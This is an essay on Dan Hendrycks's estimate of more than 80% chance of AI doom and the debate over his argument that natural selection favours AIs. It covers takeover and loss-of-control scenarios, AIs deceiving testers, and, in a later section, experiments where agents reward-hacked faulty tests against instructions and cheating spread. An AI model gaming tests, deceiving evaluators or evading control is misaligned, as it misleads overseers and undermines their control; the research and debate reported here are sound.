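# Dan Hendrycks's estimate of a more than 80% chance of AI doom

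## What Hendrycks wrote in 2023, and what the number means

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an American machine learning researcher, wrote "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past", and added, "Two years ago it was ~20%." P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence will lead to a disastrous outcome. People who use the term differ on which outcome they mean, by when, and under what conditions.

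Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. He co-founded it in 2022, the year he finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine learning researchers already knew him as the main author of the 2016 paper that introduced GELU, a mathematical function used inside neural networks, and of the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for comparing language models.

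### The wording and the date

The two sentences appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a compilation of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The compilation gives their year, 2023, but not their original source. Their shorthand, which includes a greater-than sign and a tilde, makes them look like a social media post, probably on Twitter, but that is a guess based on style.

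The editors capitalized the first letter of "my" in brackets, so Hendrycks had typed it in lower case. Either other words came before it in the sentence, or he skipped the capital, as people often do online. The editors mark cuts in other people's quotations with bracketed dots but put none between Hendrycks's two sentences, which suggests that the two were adjacent in the original. The compilation does not include any question he was answering or any further reasons he may have given.

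Hendrycks had made the figure public by 4 April 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen reported in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that Hendrycks gave a probability of doom above 80%, and asked what had justified "publicly announcing" it. Cowen was responding to Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), submitted on 28 March 2023. Another blog post, *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), discussed Cowen's post by 4 April, so Cowen almost certainly published his within that week. The figure is sometimes dated to December 2023, which is eight months too late.

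This dates the figure more securely than the wording, because Cowen paraphrased Hendrycks rather than quoting him. If Hendrycks gave the number only once, he wrote the quoted sentences between 1 January and 4 April 2023, and "two years ago" probably means early 2021. If he gave it again later in 2023, the quoted sentences could be from then. The dates would differ only by months, which doesn't affect what follows.

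### A degree of belief

An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at some fraction of a percent can point to a great many houses. Nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. A p(doom) is therefore a subjective probability: a number between 0% and 100% for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who holds such a belief at 80% should, to be consistent, give 20% to its not happening, and should find a bet at odds of 4 to 1 fair. (Betting on doom has the obvious difficulty that the winner may be unable to collect.)

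If a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. Hendrycks's estimate can't be checked this way, because doom happens once or never. Even survival would not refute it, since he left up to a 20% chance of that. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A p(doom) conveys how worried a particular person was at a particular time, and how much it should influence anyone else depends on that person's reasons.

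The shorthand comes from the rationalist community, an online circle with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and reached a still larger public in September 2026. That month, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of human extinction.

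Hendrycks's estimate was high even among people worried about AI. The compilation that quotes him also cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Of those who responded, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, more than eight times that 10% threshold.

### Which doom, by when, and on what assumptions

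The two sentences do not define doom, and the usual definitions are broad. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, says in its *List of p(doom) values* that the term most often refers to AI taking over from humanity. It can also refer to a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war caused by AI. Humanity might recover from some of these, so writers on the subject distinguish catastrophic risk, meaning devastating but possibly recoverable harm to very many people, from existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent dystopia.

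Hendrycks wrote "doom" rather than "catastrophe", which suggests but does not prove that he meant an existential outcome. Even in that sense, doom could mean either extinction or loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that decide important matters. People might live for a long time after losing control.

A person's p(doom) can more than double depending on which event counts as doom. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces both figures. If Christiano had published only "my p(doom)", readers could not have told which event he meant.

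Hendrycks gave no time horizon either. PauseAI warns that this is common and makes the numbers hard to compare. If the danger were the same every year, which is unrealistic, a total risk of 80% over ten years would mean a risk of about 15% a year, while 80% over the period from 2023 to 2100 would mean about 2% a year. Both are alarming, but someone who believed the first would expect disaster by the early 2030s, while someone who believed the second would probably expect to have decades to do something about it.

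Then there is the question of what the number takes for granted. It may be unconditional, covering the possibility that nobody ever builds AI capable of causing doom. Or it may be conditional, and mean "above 80% if somebody builds it". The two are linked by a multiplication:

P(doom) = P(someone builds such AI) × P(doom, if someone builds it)

On the unconditional reading, the chance that such AI is built and the chance that it then leads to doom must both exceed 80%, because neither can be larger than 100%. Someone who put the first at 90% would have to put the second at about 89% or more. Hendrycks claimed much less on the conditional reading. If he had thought there was only a 50% chance of anyone building such AI, a conditional estimate just above 80% would mean an overall risk just above 40%.

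Hendrycks's two sentences include no inputs that a reader could adjust. Some people do publish inputs to their estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose estimate was around 20%, said one of his was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. A reader who thinks that figure is too low can raise it and see how the estimate changes.

The assumption that matters most for policy is what people do in the meantime. The editors of the compilation object to single p(doom) figures for this reason, and would prefer several probabilities, each for a different response that society could choose. One person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but will not. A listener who mistakes the second view for the first may give up on preventing a disaster that could have been avoided. A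 note beside the number can help. In PauseAI's list, the note beside the entry for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, says that the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause", so he sees human intervention as the main way out.

Hendrycks's paper, though not the statement, gives a hint about where he stood. *AI and Evolution* (2023), a forum summary of the paper that was online by 30 March 2023, expresses optimism that careful and prudent people can make AI beneficial to humanity. It also warns of a world full of intelligent machines indifferent or hostile to humans if competition goes unchecked. Alongside a p(doom) above 80%, the optimism suggests either that he thought disaster was avoidable but expected people not to avoid it, or that he was describing the present course rather than making a final forecast. Hendrycks did not say which. The two call for different reactions, because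 the first is a judgement about how people will behave and the second is a warning about what happens if their behaviour stays the same.

Other people's estimates are vague in the same ways. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies William Leiss and Richard Smith's book on AI and extinction, comes with a caution that the estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom. The chart therefore groups people by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI from outside, as well as by their numbers.

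### From about 20% to above 80%

Hendrycks's second sentence is in some ways more informative than the first, since a change of mind has a size that one can measure. The natural tool is odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance of doom for every four of escape. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form in these terms:

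new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence was if doom is coming than if it is not. It has to be 16 to raise the odds from 1/4 to 4. For example, four independent surprises, each twice as likely if doom is coming, would produce that ratio, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

Sixteen is a minimum, because Hendrycks gave a lower bound and not a point. Near the top of the scale the probabilities look close together while the odds race away:

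| Probability in 2023 | Odds of doom | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| just over 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 36 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 76 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 396 |

All four rows fit what Hendrycks wrote. The starting figure is also uncertain. If "~20%" stood for 25%, the minimum would fall to 12, and if it stood for 15%, it would rise to about 23. He was also recalling in 2023 what he had believed in 2021, and people do not always accurately remember beliefs they have given up.

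The calculation shows how strong the evidence would have had to be for a consistent reasoner, but not what it was about. It need not have been about how dangerous AI is. For example, someone might believe throughout that advanced AI, once built, would lead to doom with 90% probability. If their estimate of the chance of it being built within the relevant period rose from 22% to 90%, their overall p(doom) would rise from about 20% to 81%, entirely because they expected faster progress. People can also revise a probability without any new evidence, by thinking harder about old arguments or by changing what they mean by "doom".

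The two quoted sentences do not give a cause for the rise. GPT-4 is one possibility, since OpenAI released it only weeks before Cowen wrote.

Hendrycks's publications from the years in between show a growing concern with risk but do not explain the number. In 2021 he and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda covering robustness, monitoring and alignment. That year he also co-wrote *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, on building agents that behave morally. In February 2022 he co-wrote recommendations to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on managing AI risks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika posted in June 2022, came closest to the subject of doom. It offers a framework for judging how a piece of AI research affects risks to society, and discusses speculative hazards ranging from weaponisation to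 AI systems that seek power.

A framework for sorting hazards can make a person take them more seriously, but it gives no reason to raise an estimate from 20% to 80%. Cowen asked Hendrycks "why are you so pessimistic?" after looking for such a reason in the natural selection paper of March 2023 and not finding one.

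## The argument from natural selection, and its critics

Cowen looked for a reason for the estimate in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper gives no probability of doom, either in the March 2023 version or in the July 2023 revision. Hendrycks writes that AIs "will likely be selfish" and that permanent human control over which AIs spread is "by default, unlikely", but he does not give a number for either claim.

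### From competition to loss of control

The argument starts with competitive pressure, the push on companies, armies and states to adopt faster or less supervised AI because rivals will. A clothing company that insisted on manual looms would lose to rivals with industrial ones, and Hendrycks expects the same to happen to a company that keeps humans in jobs AI can do faster. He therefore expects firms to hand over tasks to AI, and later decisions. Armies face a harsher choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Rational commanders might well accept the 10% risk.

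Hendrycks then asks which AIs will become common under that pressure. He relies on the Lewontin conditions, named after the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ. AI agents differ in their goals, data and abilities.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt old models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse architectures and datasets that worked.
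- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. An AI's fitness is how widely people or other AIs copy, imitate or use it.

None of this requires genes. Web browsers evolved in the same sense, as users abandoned Internet Explorer and its rivals imitated Chrome.

Hendrycks next argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off because a company's daily operations depend on it will probably outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that pleads not to be turned off may also last longer, whether or not it feels anything.

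Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it would lead AIs to cooperate with humans. Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer, and he thinks humans will have little to offer AIs that are far more capable. Kin selection favours relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection makes members of a group kinder to each other, but the most successful groups might contain no humans. AIs might also reason their way to morality, but this would protect humans only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them.

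The result is a gradual loss of control. AIs adapt faster than people do, people come to depend on them, and each year it becomes harder to stop using them. Humanity ends up as what Hendrycks calls "a displaced, second-class species".

The Lewontin conditions support this argument less than they seem to, because, as Hendrycks himself notes, car designs, musical genres and legal systems also meet them. He replies that AI agents differ from these because they can act on their own and compete with humans. The conclusion then depends on how strong the selection is and which traits it favours. He says the pressure will be high if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition is intense, but he does not measure any of these factors.

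### A worked example

For mathematical support Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, though he does not calculate anything with it. In words, the average level of a trait changes for two reasons: individuals with more of the trait leave more or fewer copies, and the copies differ from the originals. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait spread more. E is the average over the population, and Δz in the last term is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies.

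These numbers are invented for illustration. In a population of AI agents, half have strict safety constraints (z = 0) and half have weak ones (z = 1). Each strict agent leaves 1.0 copies per round and each weak agent leaves 1.1, perhaps because weak constraints let it finish jobs sooner. Average fitness is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025. If the copies are exact, the last term is zero and the share of weak agents rises by 0.025 / 1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points. The middle column below continues the calculation. The right-hand column swaps the two fitness values, as would happen if users preferred the constrained agents.

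| Round | Weak share if weak agents spread faster | Weak share if users prefer strict agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |

A small advantage, repeated, is enough to transform the population, even though nobody in the example wants weak constraints for their own sake. If stronger constraints give the advantage instead, the same arithmetic makes the population safer.

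The last term matters too. Suppose weak agents keep their 10% advantage, but in each round developers tighten the constraints on one in eleven of the new weak copies. That cancels the advantage, and the weak share slowly shrinks. This works only if developers can tell which copies are weak, which a deceptive agent would make difficult. So the equation can't show on its own whether selection endangers humans. The result depends on the fitness values and the rate of correction, and Hendrycks and his critics disagree about both.

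### No single rogue machine

Many earlier accounts of AI risk centred on a single, very capable AI that acquires the wrong goal through a flaw in training, pursues it to the extreme and suddenly overpowers everyone. The standard example is an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly against competitors that didn't share its obsession. He expects humans to lose control gradually to many AIs, rather than suddenly to one. He thinks some misalignment is inevitable but not necessarily fatal.

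Hendrycks also argues that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough. Fishers who each try to catch more fish can together empty the sea, even though none of them wants the fish to run out. Obedient AIs working for competing owners could likewise produce a result that none of the owners wants.

His remedies therefore go beyond the training of a single model. One is to improve the objectives that developers reward AIs for pursuing. An AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the course. One of Hendrycks's suggestions is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the result of their bargaining. He also proposes internal safety measures, such as tools for inspecting a network's workings or an artificial conscience, a separate module that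 blocks immoral actions. The institutions he wants include regulation like that of aviation and a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that could restrain any AI trying to seize power.

Hendrycks sees weaknesses in all of these remedies. Agents can game objectives, an AI that deceives itself can pass an honesty test, and the members of a Leviathan might collude against humans. He hopes that several imperfect layers will catch what any one of them misses, and urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. The argument is hard to convert into a p(doom), because a reader could accept every step and still put the risk at 10% if they expect the remedies to work.

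### Cowen's objections

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen mainly complained that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a model. He wanted the model to include two simple ideas.

One of Cowen's objections was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people want a ruthless assistant. Cowen thought the right-hand column of the worked example might be the realistic one, at least early on.

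Cowen's other argument came from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about hiring someone whose effort you can't fully observe. The employer, or principal, ties the agent's reward to results. If the agent doesn't mind risk, it can bear the full consequences of its performance, and the employer may do as well as if it could watch everything. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would reduce the AIs' fitness.

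Cowen also objected to Hendrycks's evidence. Hendrycks illustrates bad incentives with a Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine to be rewarded for rescuing them, and with a colonial bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. Cowen called the cases anomalous and the cobra story probably false. He also asked how well validated a model should be before its author announces such a figure, and which standards of risk communication Hendrycks was following.

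Hendrycks does not seem to have replied to Cowen publicly. The closest he comes to an answer is a passage on artificial selection in the paper's appendix, which does not mention Cowen. He argues there that people's choices are less free than they look. If one developer selects for unselfish AIs, these may be less competitive, and another developer can build selfish ones. Once a society depends on an AI, it may be too late to select against it. An agent that understands how people are testing it can behave well until the test is over. Hendrycks concludes that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is not useful here, because competition mostly determines what people select.

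This is a decent answer to the point about pleasing users. A trading firm may be very pleased with a ruthless bot if other people bear the losses. Hendrycks also notes that a product can be adopted because it only appears useful. He says less about contracts, which need a principal who can measure the results and an agent with something to lose. Both conditions might fail with a superhuman AI, but he does not examine that possibility. Cowen limited both of his ideas to the early stages of AI, so he and Hendrycks could both be right about different periods.

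The appendix does not provide the requested model, but others have since begun to build one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to programs that design their successors. At least initially, humans control the fitness function, which determines which programs get computing resources. The programs determine the probabilities of different descendants. The model therefore assumes something close to Cowen's first idea, and the danger that remains is mostly in what the programs design.

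EJT, a commenter on Hendrycks's forum summary *AI and Evolution*, disputed the inference from evolutionary selfishness to selfish motives. A parent may care for a child purely out of love, but the behaviour is still selfish in the evolutionary sense because it spreads the parent's genes. Similarly, if people preserve and copy the AIs that seem to care about human welfare, an AI could spread because it really does care. EJT granted that a selfish AI could fake this, but it would need patience, awareness of its situation and skill at deception, and people might remove it before it had all three. Hendrycks can reply that he was describing behaviour, not motives. That reply defends his definition but weakens the inference that AIs which spread well will be hostile to humans.

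### Breeding or going feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent University and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen made a more systematic case in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, but object that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing.

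Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only the minimal definition, which includes purposeful selection by people, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he relies on how blind selection works in the wild to show that it produces selfishness. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring this difference on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result.

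They judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They acknowledge that this doesn't make AI safe, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AIs. But such AIs would be dangerous because their makers wanted them to be.

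Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI that knows how people are selecting it could hide its selfishness, but they point out that it would have to be selfish already, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This objection counts against the evolutionary explanation but does little to lower the risk, because training might produce a deceptive AI by some other route. They concede that humans would find little comfort in learning that natural selection was not the cause.

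The critics also question whether competition erodes safety. Aviation and nuclear power became much safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The critics concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its workings are opaque, but they note that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. I find the aviation comparison less reassuring than they do.

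A plane crash is visible, people can trace its cause, and the industry survives to learn from it. People would learn from a permanent loss of control over AI too late to fix it. Hendrycks, who also holds up aviation as a model, notes that its rules "are written in blood" and wants AI rules to come before the accidents.

Boudry and Friederich ultimately agree with Hendrycks that selection could well make AIs selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. They disagree with him about how likely that is.

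Hendrycks does not appear to have answered them either, but others took up the question. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry noted that this is close to the distinction he and Friederich had drawn, but argued that the feral scenario is further off than the three suggest.

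Boudry and Friederich argue that when AIs borrow from each other, their lines of descent mix and the process becomes less Darwinian. Müller and his colleagues instead compare the borrowing to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they argue that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, and then find the code. They accept that control like a breeder's would lower the risk, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute. Boudry's confidence depends on people keeping such control, but Hendrycks is pessimistic because he thinks competition will make them give it up.

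### Cheating that spreads among agents

By 2026 researchers could observe behaviour spreading between AI agents. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. He told them not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the wrong answer the test expected into its code.

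When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings.

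There are signs of the same thing outside planned experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to fool a proof checker. A shared library automatically stored the fraudulent proofs, and other agents came across them there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about another case, in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

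The findings are mainly relevant to retention, the premise that later AIs resemble earlier ones. They show that a forbidden behaviour can pass from agent to agent by imitation, without anyone changing the models' weights. They are also relevant to fitness, since agents copied a cheat more often when it was marked accepted than when the same cheat was marked rejected. Hendrycks's supporters can point out that a flawed check favoured the wrong trait, as he would expect, while his critics can reply that people designed the check and could fix it. The models also differed in their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

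These experiments do not test Hendrycks's estimate of more than 80%, because the agents did not compete for survival, no company chose between safer and riskier systems, and nobody lost control of anything important. Even the evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. An agent that went straight on to a second problem in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases if its first problem had come with an accepted cheat, and in 32% if the record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Selection can build up a trait over generations only if the trait survives such handovers. Cheating might survive better if accepted cheats entered the data used to train later models, but Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misalignment.

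## Hendrycks on catastrophic risk and competition since 2023

On 30 May 2023, less than two months after Cowen's post, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement on AI risk. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable importance. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed.

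The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could Hendrycks at more than 80%. Fewer people would probably have signed if it had included a number. Its preamble says the aim was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. The press release's headline goes further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", since the statement compares priorities, not probabilities. In the release, Hendrycks said the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and asked for the same level of effort on AI.

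### Four sources of catastrophe

A month later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, set out for general readers what might go wrong. They sort the dangers by cause:

- Malicious use, where the cause is intentional. Terrorists might design a pathogen with AI's help, or a government might use AI surveillance to make a dictatorship permanent. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-discovery system so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.
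- AI race, where the cause is structural. Competitive pressure leads companies and armies to use unsafe AI even though this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks, where the cause is accidental. Researchers at OpenAI once flipped the sign of a reward by mistake, and a model that they were training to be uplifting produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.
- Rogue AIs, where the danger is internal to the technology. An AI might behave well while people test it and pursue other goals once they depend on it.

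Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish catastrophic from existential risk but don't want to treat them separately, because a catastrophic risk can become existential. For example, people could recover from a cyberattack on a power grid, but the attack might start a war they could not recover from.

The four sources of risk also worsen each other. A company in a hurry might spend too little on security, allowing someone to steal its model and give it to people who want to do harm. A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Limiting powerful AI to a few people or organizations makes terrorism harder, but it also makes it easier for them to establish a tyranny.

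The overview doesn't estimate the total risk. If the four sources were independent and each had a one in three chance of ending in doom, the chance of escaping all four would be (2/3)⁴, or just under 20%. The total risk could therefore reach Hendrycks's figure of more than 80% even if no single source was likely to end in doom. Assuming independence favors a high total, though, because if the same reckless conditions tend to produce all four disasters at once, the risks overlap and the total is lower.

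### The race between armies

Hendrycks and his co-authors devote a chapter to the AI race, starting with weapons. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and a drone probably attacked retreating fighters in Libya without human oversight. Autonomous weapons reduce the risk to the attacker's own soldiers, which removes one of the main political deterrents to war. AI could also help hide who carried out a cyberattack, leading the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

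AI also quickens the pace of combat, which gives commanders less time to make decisions and more reason to leave them to AI. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it false and did not pass it on. An automated system might have fired. The three authors call the general danger a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to each other and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. The stock market recovered quickly, whereas cities destroyed in a flash war would not.

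A state might knowingly run such risks to avoid losing a war. The overview repeats the natural selection paper's gamble with slightly different numbers, setting a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons against a 99% chance of losing a war. If automating removes the danger of defeat entirely, a commander who wants to minimise expected harm will automate unless extinction is at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 / 0.10). A government that thinks mainly of its own people may not consider extinction that much worse than conquest. But extinction would also kill everyone in enemy and neutral countries and prevent all later generations from existing, so a gamble that is reasonable for one state can be terrible for humanity as a whole.

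Also, if both sides automate, neither gains an advantage, and two independent 10% risks of extinction combine to 19%. Sixteen such risks would bring the total above 80%. The 10% is illustrative, so Hendrycks's figure can't be derived from it, but the calculation shows one way a series of decisions that each look tolerable could lead to a p(doom) like his.

Leaders have accepted odds of this kind before. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Both superpowers had kept building weapons despite the danger because each feared falling behind. This history can also be reassuring, because the two governments later found ways to limit the danger, as Hendrycks had pointed out in May. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would answer that both countries survived 1962 partly through luck.

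### The race between companies

The three rely on industrial history for their examples of companies. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried an aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The owner of the Bhopal plant had cut maintenance and training as profits fell, before a gas leak there killed thousands.

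These cases support the claim that competition can erode safety, but people recovered from all of them, and courts and regulators had a chance to respond. Disasters can also happen without competition. The overview's chapter on organizations opens with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when the space race had largely faded, and also discusses Chernobyl. Ending the race would therefore remove only one source of risk.

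Automation could make AI different from cars, because the work that companies hand over to AI may include AI research itself. The overview gives the example of 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person. They would do a million researcher-years of work every year, and safety rules written for human speeds would be out of date almost at once. Meanwhile, people would lose the skills needed to run things themselves. The overview calls this enfeeblement, and it could lead to loss of control without any AI seizing power. The evolutionary argument is included as a longer-run version of the same worry.

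Their remedies for the race include:

- safety regulation with the same standards for every company;
- records of the data that companies use for training;
- human control over important decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons;
- AI tools to defend against cyberattacks;
- international agreements with verification and enforcement;
- public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

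Elsewhere in the overview, they propose an international off-switch that would work on all countries' AI systems. They answer the objection that stopping AI would require a global surveillance state by arguing that advanced AI depends on expensive chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium.

The most ambitious of these remedies require rivals to agree, which is hard for the reasons given in the rest of the chapter. A treaty helps a state only if the others keep to it, and the first to cheat might win. Cyberdefence is the main exception, because a country can improve its own without its rivals' agreement.

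### "Serious but not insurmountable"

Hendrycks and colleagues use those words to sum up the risks. They sound odd from someone who had recently put the chance of doom above 80%. A surgeon who called an operation manageable but said that four in five patients would die would need to explain how both could be true.

The two can nevertheless be consistent, if he expected people to fail at something they could do. The overview names failure to coordinate and stop AI races as "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". So the risk can be split according to whether people stop them:

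P(doom) = P(races continue) × P(doom, if they continue) + P(races stop) × P(doom, if they stop)

Someone who thinks doom is 90% likely if the races continue and 10% likely if they stop regards the problem as largely solvable. If they also think there is a 90% chance that the races will continue, their p(doom) is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they come to expect a 50% chance that coordination will stop the races, their p(doom) falls to 50%, though they have learned nothing new about AI. These numbers are invented, and Hendrycks has not broken down his estimate in this way.

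The overview recommends slow development until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. If Hendrycks's 80% estimate referred to this century, the risk would have to fall by a factor of 80,000 to reach that level.

In September 2023, Hendrycks predicted "an 80% chance" of a catastrophe if there were an international arms race, according to TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks*. By then he had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although CAIS's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would probably intensify competition. He told TIME that the warning still stood: "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor."

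Taken literally, this figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without an arms race, weighted by how likely each case is. If the risk is 80% with an arms race and more than 80% overall, it must be more than 80% without one, which makes no sense for someone who regards competition as the largest factor. "Catastrophe" is also a broader term than "doom", so the chance of doom in an arms race should be at most 80%. Hendrycks may have become slightly less pessimistic since the spring, or he may have rounded both figures. The most natural explanation is that he was already assuming an arms race when he gave the earlier figure, which supports reading that figure as a warning about the present course.

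### Deterrence by sabotage

By 2025 Hendrycks was relying less on rivals' willingness to agree. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) address governments directly. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

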